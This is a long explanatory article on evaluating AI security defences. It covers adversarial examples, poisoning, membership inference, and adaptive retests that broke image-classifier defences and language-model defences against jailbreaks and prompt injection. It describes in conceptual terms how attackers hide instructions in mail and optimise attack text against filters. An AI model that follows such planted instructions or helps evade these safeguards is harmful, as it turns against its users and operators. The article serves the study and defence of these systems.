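# Security and privacy mitigations for AI: adaptive attacks, gaps in regulation, and certification

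## What it takes to test a security or privacy mitigation

AI systems face deliberate attacks as well as ordinary errors. Spammers reword their messages until they get past a filter, users coax chatbots into giving answers the developer has forbidden, and outsiders try to recover personal records from a model's training data. A mitigation, or defence, is a measure meant to stop an attack or limit its harm. Developers put filters in front of their models, train them to refuse or ignore hostile instructions, and use privacy techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person.

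Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and defences. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace some of the field's early results to 2004, when researchers showed how to fool simple spam filters. They warn that although cryptographers can often prove a cipher is secure under stated conditions, nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers mostly adopt a mitigation because it appears to work, so how they tested it matters a great deal. Testing is also becoming a legal matter, because the EU's AI Act will oblige providers of high-risk systems to guard against several of these attacks.

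### The main attacks

In an *evasion* attack, someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a face-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames.

A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. This is possible because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material to work on as a single stream of text. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that markers separate the parts but do not reliably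 keep the model from confusing them. He mentions 18 scientific preprints in which a researcher found hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a good verdict, though it is unclear how well they worked. An attack can do more harm when the model runs an *agent*, a system that can act through tools such as a mail account or a browser.

*Poisoning* happens during training. An attacker who controls part of the training data adds examples that degrade the model or teach it to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears. The attacker may need only a tiny share of the data. Rescorla cites an experiment in which 250 examples were enough.

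Privacy attacks target a model's training data. *Membership inference* works out whether a given record was in that data, which is sensitive information if the data came from, say, the patients of an HIV clinic. An attacker can attempt it just by sending the model queries. *Data extraction* gets a model to output pieces of its training data.

### Threat models and levels of access

The claim "this filter stops prompt injection" can't be tested until it specifies who is attacking and what they can do. The claim is trivially false if the attacker can rewrite the model's parameters, and nothing could refute it if the developer can dismiss every successful attack as something no real attacker would do.

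Testing a mitigation requires a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence because it makes the defence's claims falsifiable. A tester who defeats the defence by means the threat model excludes may have learned something useful about the defence's limits, but has not refuted its claims.

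That rule lets developers write a threat model so narrow that their claim is true but worthless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, therefore recommends that threat models assume, at a minimum, an attacker who knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

Access largely determines what feedback an attacker gets while working on an attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

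- **Full access** ("white-box"). The attacker has the model's parameters, can watch its internal states and can compute *gradients*, which indicate how to change each part of the input to push the output in a desired direction.
- **Output scores only.** The attacker sends inputs and sees the probabilities or raw scores that the model assigns to the possible answers. It's a game of warmer and colder: a failed attempt still shows whether the last change helped.
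- **Output text only.** The attacker sees the final answer and nothing else, like an ordinary customer of a chatbot. (For a classifier, the equivalent is the bare label.)

Limiting an attacker's access makes attacks harder, but it is a poor substitute for a defence. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even without inside access. An attacker can also build an attack on a different, publicly downloadable model and then try it on the target. Such attacks often *transfer*, meaning that they also work on the target.

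In principle, a defence that withstands an attacker with full access also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. In practice, a full-access test supports that conclusion only if the tester uses the access well. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, including manual attacks by people. So a developer's "white-box test" of a chatbot may be weaker than a test by a skilled person who can only use the chat window.

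### Why a good average is not security

Engineers measure ordinary accuracy by drawing a sample of typical inputs and counting the errors. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $y$ for the correct answer, and $L$ for the size of the error. The quantity of interest is then an average over typical cases:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of it. An attacker, though, does not draw inputs at random. Starting from some input $x$, the attacker looks among all the altered versions $x'$ that the threat model allows and takes the one that does the most damage. For images, Carlini and colleagues describe the allowed versions as those within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original, which gives

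$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two inputs are. The only real difference is the "max", and it changes the nature of the job. Sampling no longer suffices; the tester has to *search*, usually through far too many possibilities to check them all. Whatever the tester finds is therefore only a lower bound on the damage. A better searcher might find something worse.

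Carlini and colleagues illustrate how far apart the two quantities can be with a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. But an attacker who finds a failing input can use it repeatedly.

Average results can also hide privacy failures, because a model may leak a great deal about one person in its training data and nothing about most of the others.

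### Kerckhoffs's principle, and why testers must adapt

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers therefore assume that the method is public and keep the key secret. Security engineers still follow this principle because designs leak, employees change jobs, and a patient outsider can infer a lot by watching what gets blocked.

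Carlini and colleagues allow a defence for an AI system to keep a secret under two conditions. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every query qualifies, as long as the attacker is assumed to know how the noise is distributed. A fixed random number added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected outputs from the actual ones.

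Suppose an attacker knows a defence's design and picks the worst input for it. A collection of old attacks contains inputs that worked against other designs, so it will include the worst input for a new defence only by luck. This is even less likely because the developer has probably seen the same collection and built the defence to handle it. Running those old attacks is a *static evaluation*. To learn what an informed attacker would achieve, the tester has to design or tune an attack against this particular defence, which is called an *adaptive attack*. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be "of very limited utility".

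Some evidence suggests that real attackers are seldom so thorough. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages was uncertain about, and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. This seems a good reason to write realistic threat models, which assume modest access and a modest budget where that fits the case. But it doesn't justify testing only against a fixed list of old attacks, because even an attacker using an image editor can try again after a failure.

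How much computing power to allow the attacker is harder to settle. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a large amount, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it holds out. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography, but they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. That delay might still be useful to a company deciding what to deploy. A defence's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power the attacker was allowed.

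### One filter, two scores

In a hypothetical example, an assistant reads a user's mail and can send replies, and a filter screens each incoming message for planted instructions. The filter is a small classifier that its developer trained on ordinary mail and several thousand known injections. It gives each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above 0.5.

The developer starts with a static evaluation. She prepares 200 tasks, such as "summarise today's mail", and hides in each one an injection from a public collection, excluding any that were in the filter's training data. Then she counts the tasks in which the assistant follows the injection. There are two, which gives an honest attack success rate of 1 percent, counted per task.

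A second tester gets the same assistant, filter and 200 tasks, plus the filter's documentation and its suspicion scores. He reads that the training injections all came from public collections. Public injections tend to look alike, so the filter may have learned what old injections look like rather than what makes a message an injection. He rewords a few of them, keeping the aim the same, and their scores drop. He then sets 100 tasks aside and uses the other 100 to develop an attack. A program proposes variants, he records each one's score and whether the assistant obeyed, and the program builds new variants from the best. After a few thousand queries, he freezes the attack and tries it on the 100 tasks he set aside, and the assistant obeys in 90 of them.

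The same filter therefore scores 1 percent against attackers who have never heard of it and 90 percent against an attacker who has studied it, and both numbers are correct. If the developer adds the new messages to the training data, the filter may well block them all, but she will again know only how it performs against known attacks. She also needs to report how much legitimate mail the filter blocks, because a filter that blocks everything would score zero in both tests.

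The second tester's routine is ordinary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a 2020 tutorial built around thirteen published defences, describes much the same steps: reading the paper for reasons the defence might fail, reading the source code for more, then building an attack based on the most promising hypotheses. The tutorial criticises the original evaluations but leaves open whether the underlying techniques have merit.

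A model that resists known attacks can still be vulnerable to attacks developed specifically for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on another. The best succeeded in 81 percent of cases, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments they weren't designed for.

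The number of attempts also matters. On five harmful tasks, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57 percent for a single attempt and 80 percent when it tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Since the average reached only 80 percent, attacks must have succeeded far less often on some tasks than on others, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

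About a year later, a public competition targeted 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model. The sharp differences between models in how many attacks succeeded are more useful evidence, since at least one success per model is weak evidence on its own given so many attempts. Specific defences have done no better under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve, most with success rates above 90 percent.

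When an adaptive attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack was weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Carlini and colleagues suggest checks, mostly for image classifiers, that help tell the two apart. The tester can let the attack change the input more, which should raise its success rate, eventually to 100 percent. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. The tester can also try the attack on a defence that others have already broken, and check that it beats off-the-shelf attacks. If an attack passes these checks, its failure is stronger evidence that the defence works, but not proof.

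### Test results, guarantees, audits and certificates

People often use these four terms as if they were interchangeable, and the mail filter helps to keep them apart.

A *test result* is a number reported with the conditions of the test, such as the version of the filter, the tasks, and the attacker's access and budget. If one test gives 90 percent and another gives 1 percent, readers can't tell which to believe without knowing those conditions.

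A *robustness guarantee* is a mathematical proof that no input change of a stated kind and size alters a model's output. Within those bounds it holds against every attacker, including those not yet born. The bounds are the catch. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover a specific set of examples and leave the next, unseen input unproven. For the mail filter it is not even clear what to prove, since two injections can share an aim and hardly a word, so "small change" has no obvious meaning. (Differential privacy is also a mathematical guarantee, but of a different property: it limits how much any one person's record can change what a training procedure outputs.)

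An *audit* is an examination, preferably by an outsider, of whether a product or organisation meets criteria set in advance. It may include attacks on the system but does not have to. An auditor could confirm that the mail company has a security policy, logs its incidents and ran the test it says it ran, without sending the assistant any hostile messages.

A *security certificate* is an assessor's attestation that a product or organisation met stated security requirements. Research papers also use "certified robustness" to mean a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but a security certificate is not a mathematical proof. Its value depends on the requirements. For example, if they ask the provider to test a prompt injection filter against known injections and keep the attack success rate below 5 percent, a filter with a 1 percent rate passes, even if it hasn't been tested against new attacks.

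## Image classifiers: broken defences and mathematical guarantees

Researchers learned to test defences adaptively by breaking many of them on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Three retests between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 published schemes for resisting or detecting adversarial examples. The developers' claims held up for only two schemes, both of which relied on adversarial training (explained below).

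Most of the experiments used two collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object.

### How an attack finds an adversarial example

A training program adjusts a classifier's parameters to lower its *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient shows which way to move each parameter. An attacker with full access can use the same machinery for the opposite purpose, leaving the parameters alone and adjusting the picture so that the loss rises:

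$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\epsilon$ again limits its size. One measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value, commonly limited to 8 of the 255 grey levels. Another is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets an attacker make a few big changes or many tiny ones.

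The standard algorithm is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient, moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that exceeds the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, this reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to about zero.

If a defence adds a detector or a cleaning step, the attacker has to rewrite $L$ so that a high value means the whole defence has failed, and doing this well is much of the skill in an adaptive attack.

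### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. They tested the detectors against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how it works but not its parameters, and one who knows everything.

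Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their developers had reported, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had. One detector had caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks, but it caught 81 percent from the stronger attack and also rejected 28 percent of unaltered images. When Carlini and Wagner had full knowledge of the detectors, they evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

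One detector appeared to work because of a quirk of MNIST. It relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, which arose because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame and the usual attacks left faint marks on the border. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared.

The strongest of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60 percent of the images. Had they stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They traced the failure to their loss function, wrote a better one and succeeded 98 percent of the time. The detector did force them to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, but these were still too small to see.

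### Hiding the gradient, 2018

A year later Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed resistance to an attacker with full access but offered no proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* they report that seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

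*Thermometer encoding*, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up in steps, like a thermometer. A slight change to the value usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack program therefore can't follow the gradient to find images that fool the classifier, although those images still exist.

Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real defence, but computed the gradient as if the defence's steps were a smooth ramp. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in the right direction often enough to guide an attack made of many small changes to the image. This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, whereas the developers' own attack had reduced it only to 50 percent.

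Other defences used randomness to obscure the gradient. One resized and padded each image at random, and its developers called an attack covering all the variations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the variations, which reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Still other defences used a very long chain of computation that made the gradient vanish or explode.

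Developers can also hide a gradient by accident. A defence retested in 2020 ended by taking the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradients unstable, and attacks succeeded once the testers removed them.

Test results can show signs of hidden gradients. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. The developers of thermometer encoding had such a sign in their own results. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80 percent under their full-access attack but 67 percent on images borrowed from an attack on a different model. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been faulty.

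### Why adversarial training did better

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training procedure. The version by Madry and colleagues that Athalye's team tested looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the search described above, and the outer part is ordinary training. In each round, the program attacks the current model, then trains it to label the resulting images correctly. The attack used in training is therefore adaptive. If the parameters shift towards a trick that stops the last round's images, the program searches in the next round for images that defeat it.

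Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence too and could not refute its developers' claims. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to about 8 levels. The other defence whose claims held up relied partly on images prepared in advance by attacking an earlier model, and on one-step attacks during training, which take little compute. It kept only 15 percent accuracy with changes half that size, where Madry's version kept over 70 percent. Its developers' claim held up because they had tested it properly and claimed only 16 percent. The two defences differ in other ways as well, but the gap is what one would expect if robustness depends on training against fresh, strong attacks.

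By the same reasoning, a weak training attack should produce a weak model, and this happened repeatedly. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30 percent accuracy under attack, well below adversarial training alone, apparently because the hidden gradient had weakened the attack used in training.

Adversarial training also has limits. Even the 47 percent model misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Athalye and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to large photograph collections, and that training against changes measured one way gives limited protection against changes measured another way.

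### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks, 2020

Developers responded to these results by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined whether this testing had made the newer defences sound. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, they chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them.

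Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack written for another defence. Others had written their own but given it a poor objective. One defence gave each class its own detector, and an image passed if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted most of the allowed change to the image because fooling one detector was enough. Tramèr and colleagues, who had initially expected this defence to hold, targeted one class at a time and reduced accuracy under attack from 30 to 11 percent.

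Another defence added noise to an image and rejected it if the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4 percent of adversarial images. The attacks they had tried produced images that the classifier was either far too sure or barely sure about, which made them easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose internal scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and the defence detected none of them.

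The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with no colour value changed by more than about 8 levels.

| Defence | Developers' test | Retest | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which switches off all but the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
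| ME-Net, which masks and rebuilds images, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Carlini is an author of all three retests, so the results come mostly from one small group of attackers. This matters less because anyone can check whether a classifier mislabels an image, without relying on the attackers' judgement. Tramèr's team released its code, and the developers of every defence but one acknowledged that the attacks worked (the remaining group did not reply). A more serious limitation is that none of the three teams chose defences at random, so their counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

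Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, so the failures don't seem to have come from a lack of technology either. Language-model developers later repeated many of the same mistakes.

### Randomised smoothing

Confidence in any of these defences, including adversarial training, depends on failed attempts to break it. Randomised smoothing, introduced around 2019, offers a proof instead. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all, and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how many copies get each label.

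Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe smoothing as much easier to apply than the main alternative, which traces whole ranges of inputs through the network and needs a lot of memory. Smoothing works with almost any model, though it has to run the model many times for each image. (One early way of proving the guarantee borrowed its mathematics from differential privacy.) The best-performing version guarantees that the label stays the same for every change smaller than

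$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where:

- $R$ is the guaranteed radius, in straight-line distance, with colour values running from 0 to 1.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- $p_A$ is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up.
- $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90 percent of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations.

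The formula for $R$ relies on the noise following a bell curve. Moving the image a distance $r$ moves the noise cloud by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the winner's position on the curve by $r/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The vote can't flip until the two positions meet, and $R$ is the value of $r$ at which they do. The program estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from the sample, using a cautiously low value for $p_A$ and a cautiously high one for $p_B$, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

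Take $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Then

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of size 0.64 evenly over all of them, each value moves by $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.0017$, or about 0.4 of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The attacker could instead apply the whole change to a single colour value and move it by 163 levels.

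A sticker in the scene that covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each of their colour values by half the full range produces a distance of about 26, roughly forty times the guaranteed radius. The proof does not cover a change that large, so the sticker may or may not fool the classifier. The proof also does not cover the usual test, in which every value may move by 8 levels, because changing them all by that much gives a distance of about 12.

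### Does a guarantee make a model secure?

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but warn that people will read more into the word "guarantee" than the proof supports.

Cullen and colleagues start from the definition of the radius, which is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that gets a different label. The radius does not depend on whether the current label is correct. If an attacker has already altered an image and the classifier confidently mislabels it, smoothing will issue a guarantee for the wrong label. They also describe a hypothetical classifier that gives every image the same label with the same score, which would be useless even though it would receive a guarantee on every input.

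I would put the consequence like this: a guarantee on a single incoming image can't tell the operator whether somebody has tampered with it.

That objection is weaker for a whole test set, because the tester knows the correct labels. If 60 percent of the test images get the right label with a radius of at least 0.64, an attacker who changes each image by no more than that distance cannot push accuracy on the set below 60 percent, apart from the small chance that the sampling gave a wrong result.

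Cullen and colleagues also object to how little the guarantees cover. Current radii are often too small to include changes that nobody would notice. Guarantees of this type usually don't protect against rotating or shifting the picture, and they don't address poisoned training data or theft of the model. Publishing the radius may help an attacker by showing where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing it only to people with trusted access. They worry most that companies will rely on the guarantee and drop their other precautions.

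Even partial protection is useful, because a proof excludes a whole family of attacks within its bounds, and the 2017–2020 retests suggest how valuable that is. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They offer no study of how users react to such guarantees, and they call for that research. Their case is strong against a bare claim that a model is "certified robust", but much weaker against a claim that states the radius, the measure of distance and the share of test images covered.

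*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, mentions a "Shadow Attack" designed to break defences that have mathematical guarantees. A correct proof can't fail within its own bounds, so such an attack has to go outside them or exploit a bug in the software. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites work that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

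### Automating the tests

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Other researchers nevertheless built AutoAttack (2020), a standard set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. According to Talluri, its developers ran it on more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than originally claimed for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now ranks models using a fixed set of attacks.

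A fixed set of attacks is a good minimum test, but it is still a static evaluation once developers know which attacks it contains. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Hidden gradients have also returned in newer forms. One popular defence uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each picture before classifying it, much as PixelDefend did with an older generator. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this protection collapses once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and samples enough of the randomness. Another group found that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under certain settings.

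Most rankings also consider one type of change at a time. In 2023, researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When scored on their worst results, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri designed his own framework to address these problems. It checks for hidden gradients before running attacks that need a lot of computation, and it reports the worst result across several measures of change. He says 92 percent of its warnings about hidden gradients were correct, but his paper is a single-author preprint, so that figure needs independent confirmation.

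Another approach is to have a language model write a new attack for each defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well this works. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 of those papers. These papers yielded 51 working implementations, to which they added 24 tidy versions written for a course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

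Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course versions but far fewer of the real ones (the paper gives both 13 and 17 percent). The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 course versions and 11 of the 51 real defences. Much of the difficulty came before any attack began, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the real defences into a form it could run properly and obtained usable gradients for 22. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

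These attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Far more capable models have since replaced the ones in the benchmark, so its scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack in their benchmark doesn't prove a defence is worthless, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

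## Defences for language models, retested by adaptive attackers

Most developers of language-model defences have gone back to static evaluations, which the image-classifier retests discredited. Some also run a general-purpose attack program, usually with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this "strictly worse" than the state of the image field a decade ago.

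One reason is that strong attacks on text are harder to automate, so defenders have no program that reliably finds them. An image can change by tiny amounts, so a program can follow the gradient to an adversarial example faster than any person could find one. Text comes in separate *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and replacing one can change a model's answer unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise a string of only 20 tokens, and skilled people using trial and error still tend to do better. The problem is also less clearly defined. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" response, and that researchers often let the attacker prompt the model in any way or even retrain it.

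In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a retest of twelve defences. The paper later appeared at the computer-security conference USENIX Security 2026.

### One loop, four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study repeats the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing new ones. Nasr and colleagues carefully applied existing attack ideas to each defence and don't claim to have invented anything.

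In the gradient version, a program with full access to the model works out which token replacements would make the forbidden answer more likely, tries them and keeps the best. The team used this method against only one defence because it is unreliable on text.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It sends a text, receives the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. After many sessions on the same example, a training program adjusts the attacker's parameters so that it produces more texts like the high-scoring ones. The team also gave the attacker the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

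The search version improves the attack texts without changing the attacking model's parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a few earlier attempts, given what each one achieved, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10. These scores distinguish near misses from other failures. The program keeps the best attempts of several different kinds to keep the pool varied. Each search could use up to 800 queries.

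The human version was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched the agent work, and revised what they had written. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running.

The team ran most of the prompt-injection tests on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles work such as mail, chat and travel bookings. The user gives the agent a task, the attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The jailbreak tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

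### Instructions added to the prompt

The simplest defences only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that distinguish the trusted parts of the text and tells the model to pay extra attention to them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still attends to it.

AgentDojo's own fixed attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on three of the four models tested, and human participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Both defences emphasise the user's task. Attackers got round them by presenting their own demand as a step the task required, which extra emphasis on the task does not prevent.

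The 1 percent figure also overstates how well Spotlighting works. It comes from a test on a model whose developers had already trained it to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 28 percent of cases with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it, so the defence had almost no effect even against an old attack.

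RPO, a third prompting defence, addresses jailbreaks with protective wording that a program optimises against earlier attacks. The reinforcement learning attack beat RPO in 98 percent of cases and the gradient attack in 96 percent. Across all three defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without the added wording.

### Training on known attacks

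Other developers generate attacks and train the model to resist them. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign do it for prompt injection. *Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents its model as the first fully open-source language model with a built-in defence and commercial-grade performance.

Meta SecAlign's developers reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96 percent. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against StruQ, the aim was to make the model print a set phrase instead of doing its task. Most of these attacks imitated the format of the developer's instructions.

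Nasr and colleagues compare these three defences with adversarial training for image models, which gave real robustness only when every round of training used new attacks on the current model. The three defences relied instead on attacks that a model could learn to recognise one by one. The developers almost certainly knew that history. David Wagner, who helped write the 2017 and 2018 image retests, is a co-developer of both StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Another StruQ developer, Chawin Sitawarin, ran the search attacks in the new study. Public rebuttals from the developers of the twelve defences are hard to find.

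### Separate detectors

A detector screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Developers like detectors because they can add them without changing the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary detector from Google.

The search attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, it succeeded in at least 90 percent of cases against three of the detectors and in 71 percent against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes. A detector that sees a request to forward a file out of context can't distinguish an injection from something the user wants. It could block more of these injections only by also blocking more legitimate mail.

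PIGuard got a better result but made the agent much less useful. With it, the agent completed only 39 percent of its users' tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 74 percent undefended. Nasr and colleagues also doubt whether PIGuard's resistance would survive tuning to an acceptable rate of false alarms. PromptGuard left the agent nearly as useful but stopped very little, since the fixed attack still succeeded in 26 percent of cases. Combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks either. The team still thinks detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

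### Hidden checks

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel gives the incoming text to a second model, along with a secret key, and asks that model to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the system rejects the text, because it presumably contained an instruction that diverted the model. The developers trained the second model with adaptive attackers in mind and reported that it missed almost no attacks, even when tested against GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks.

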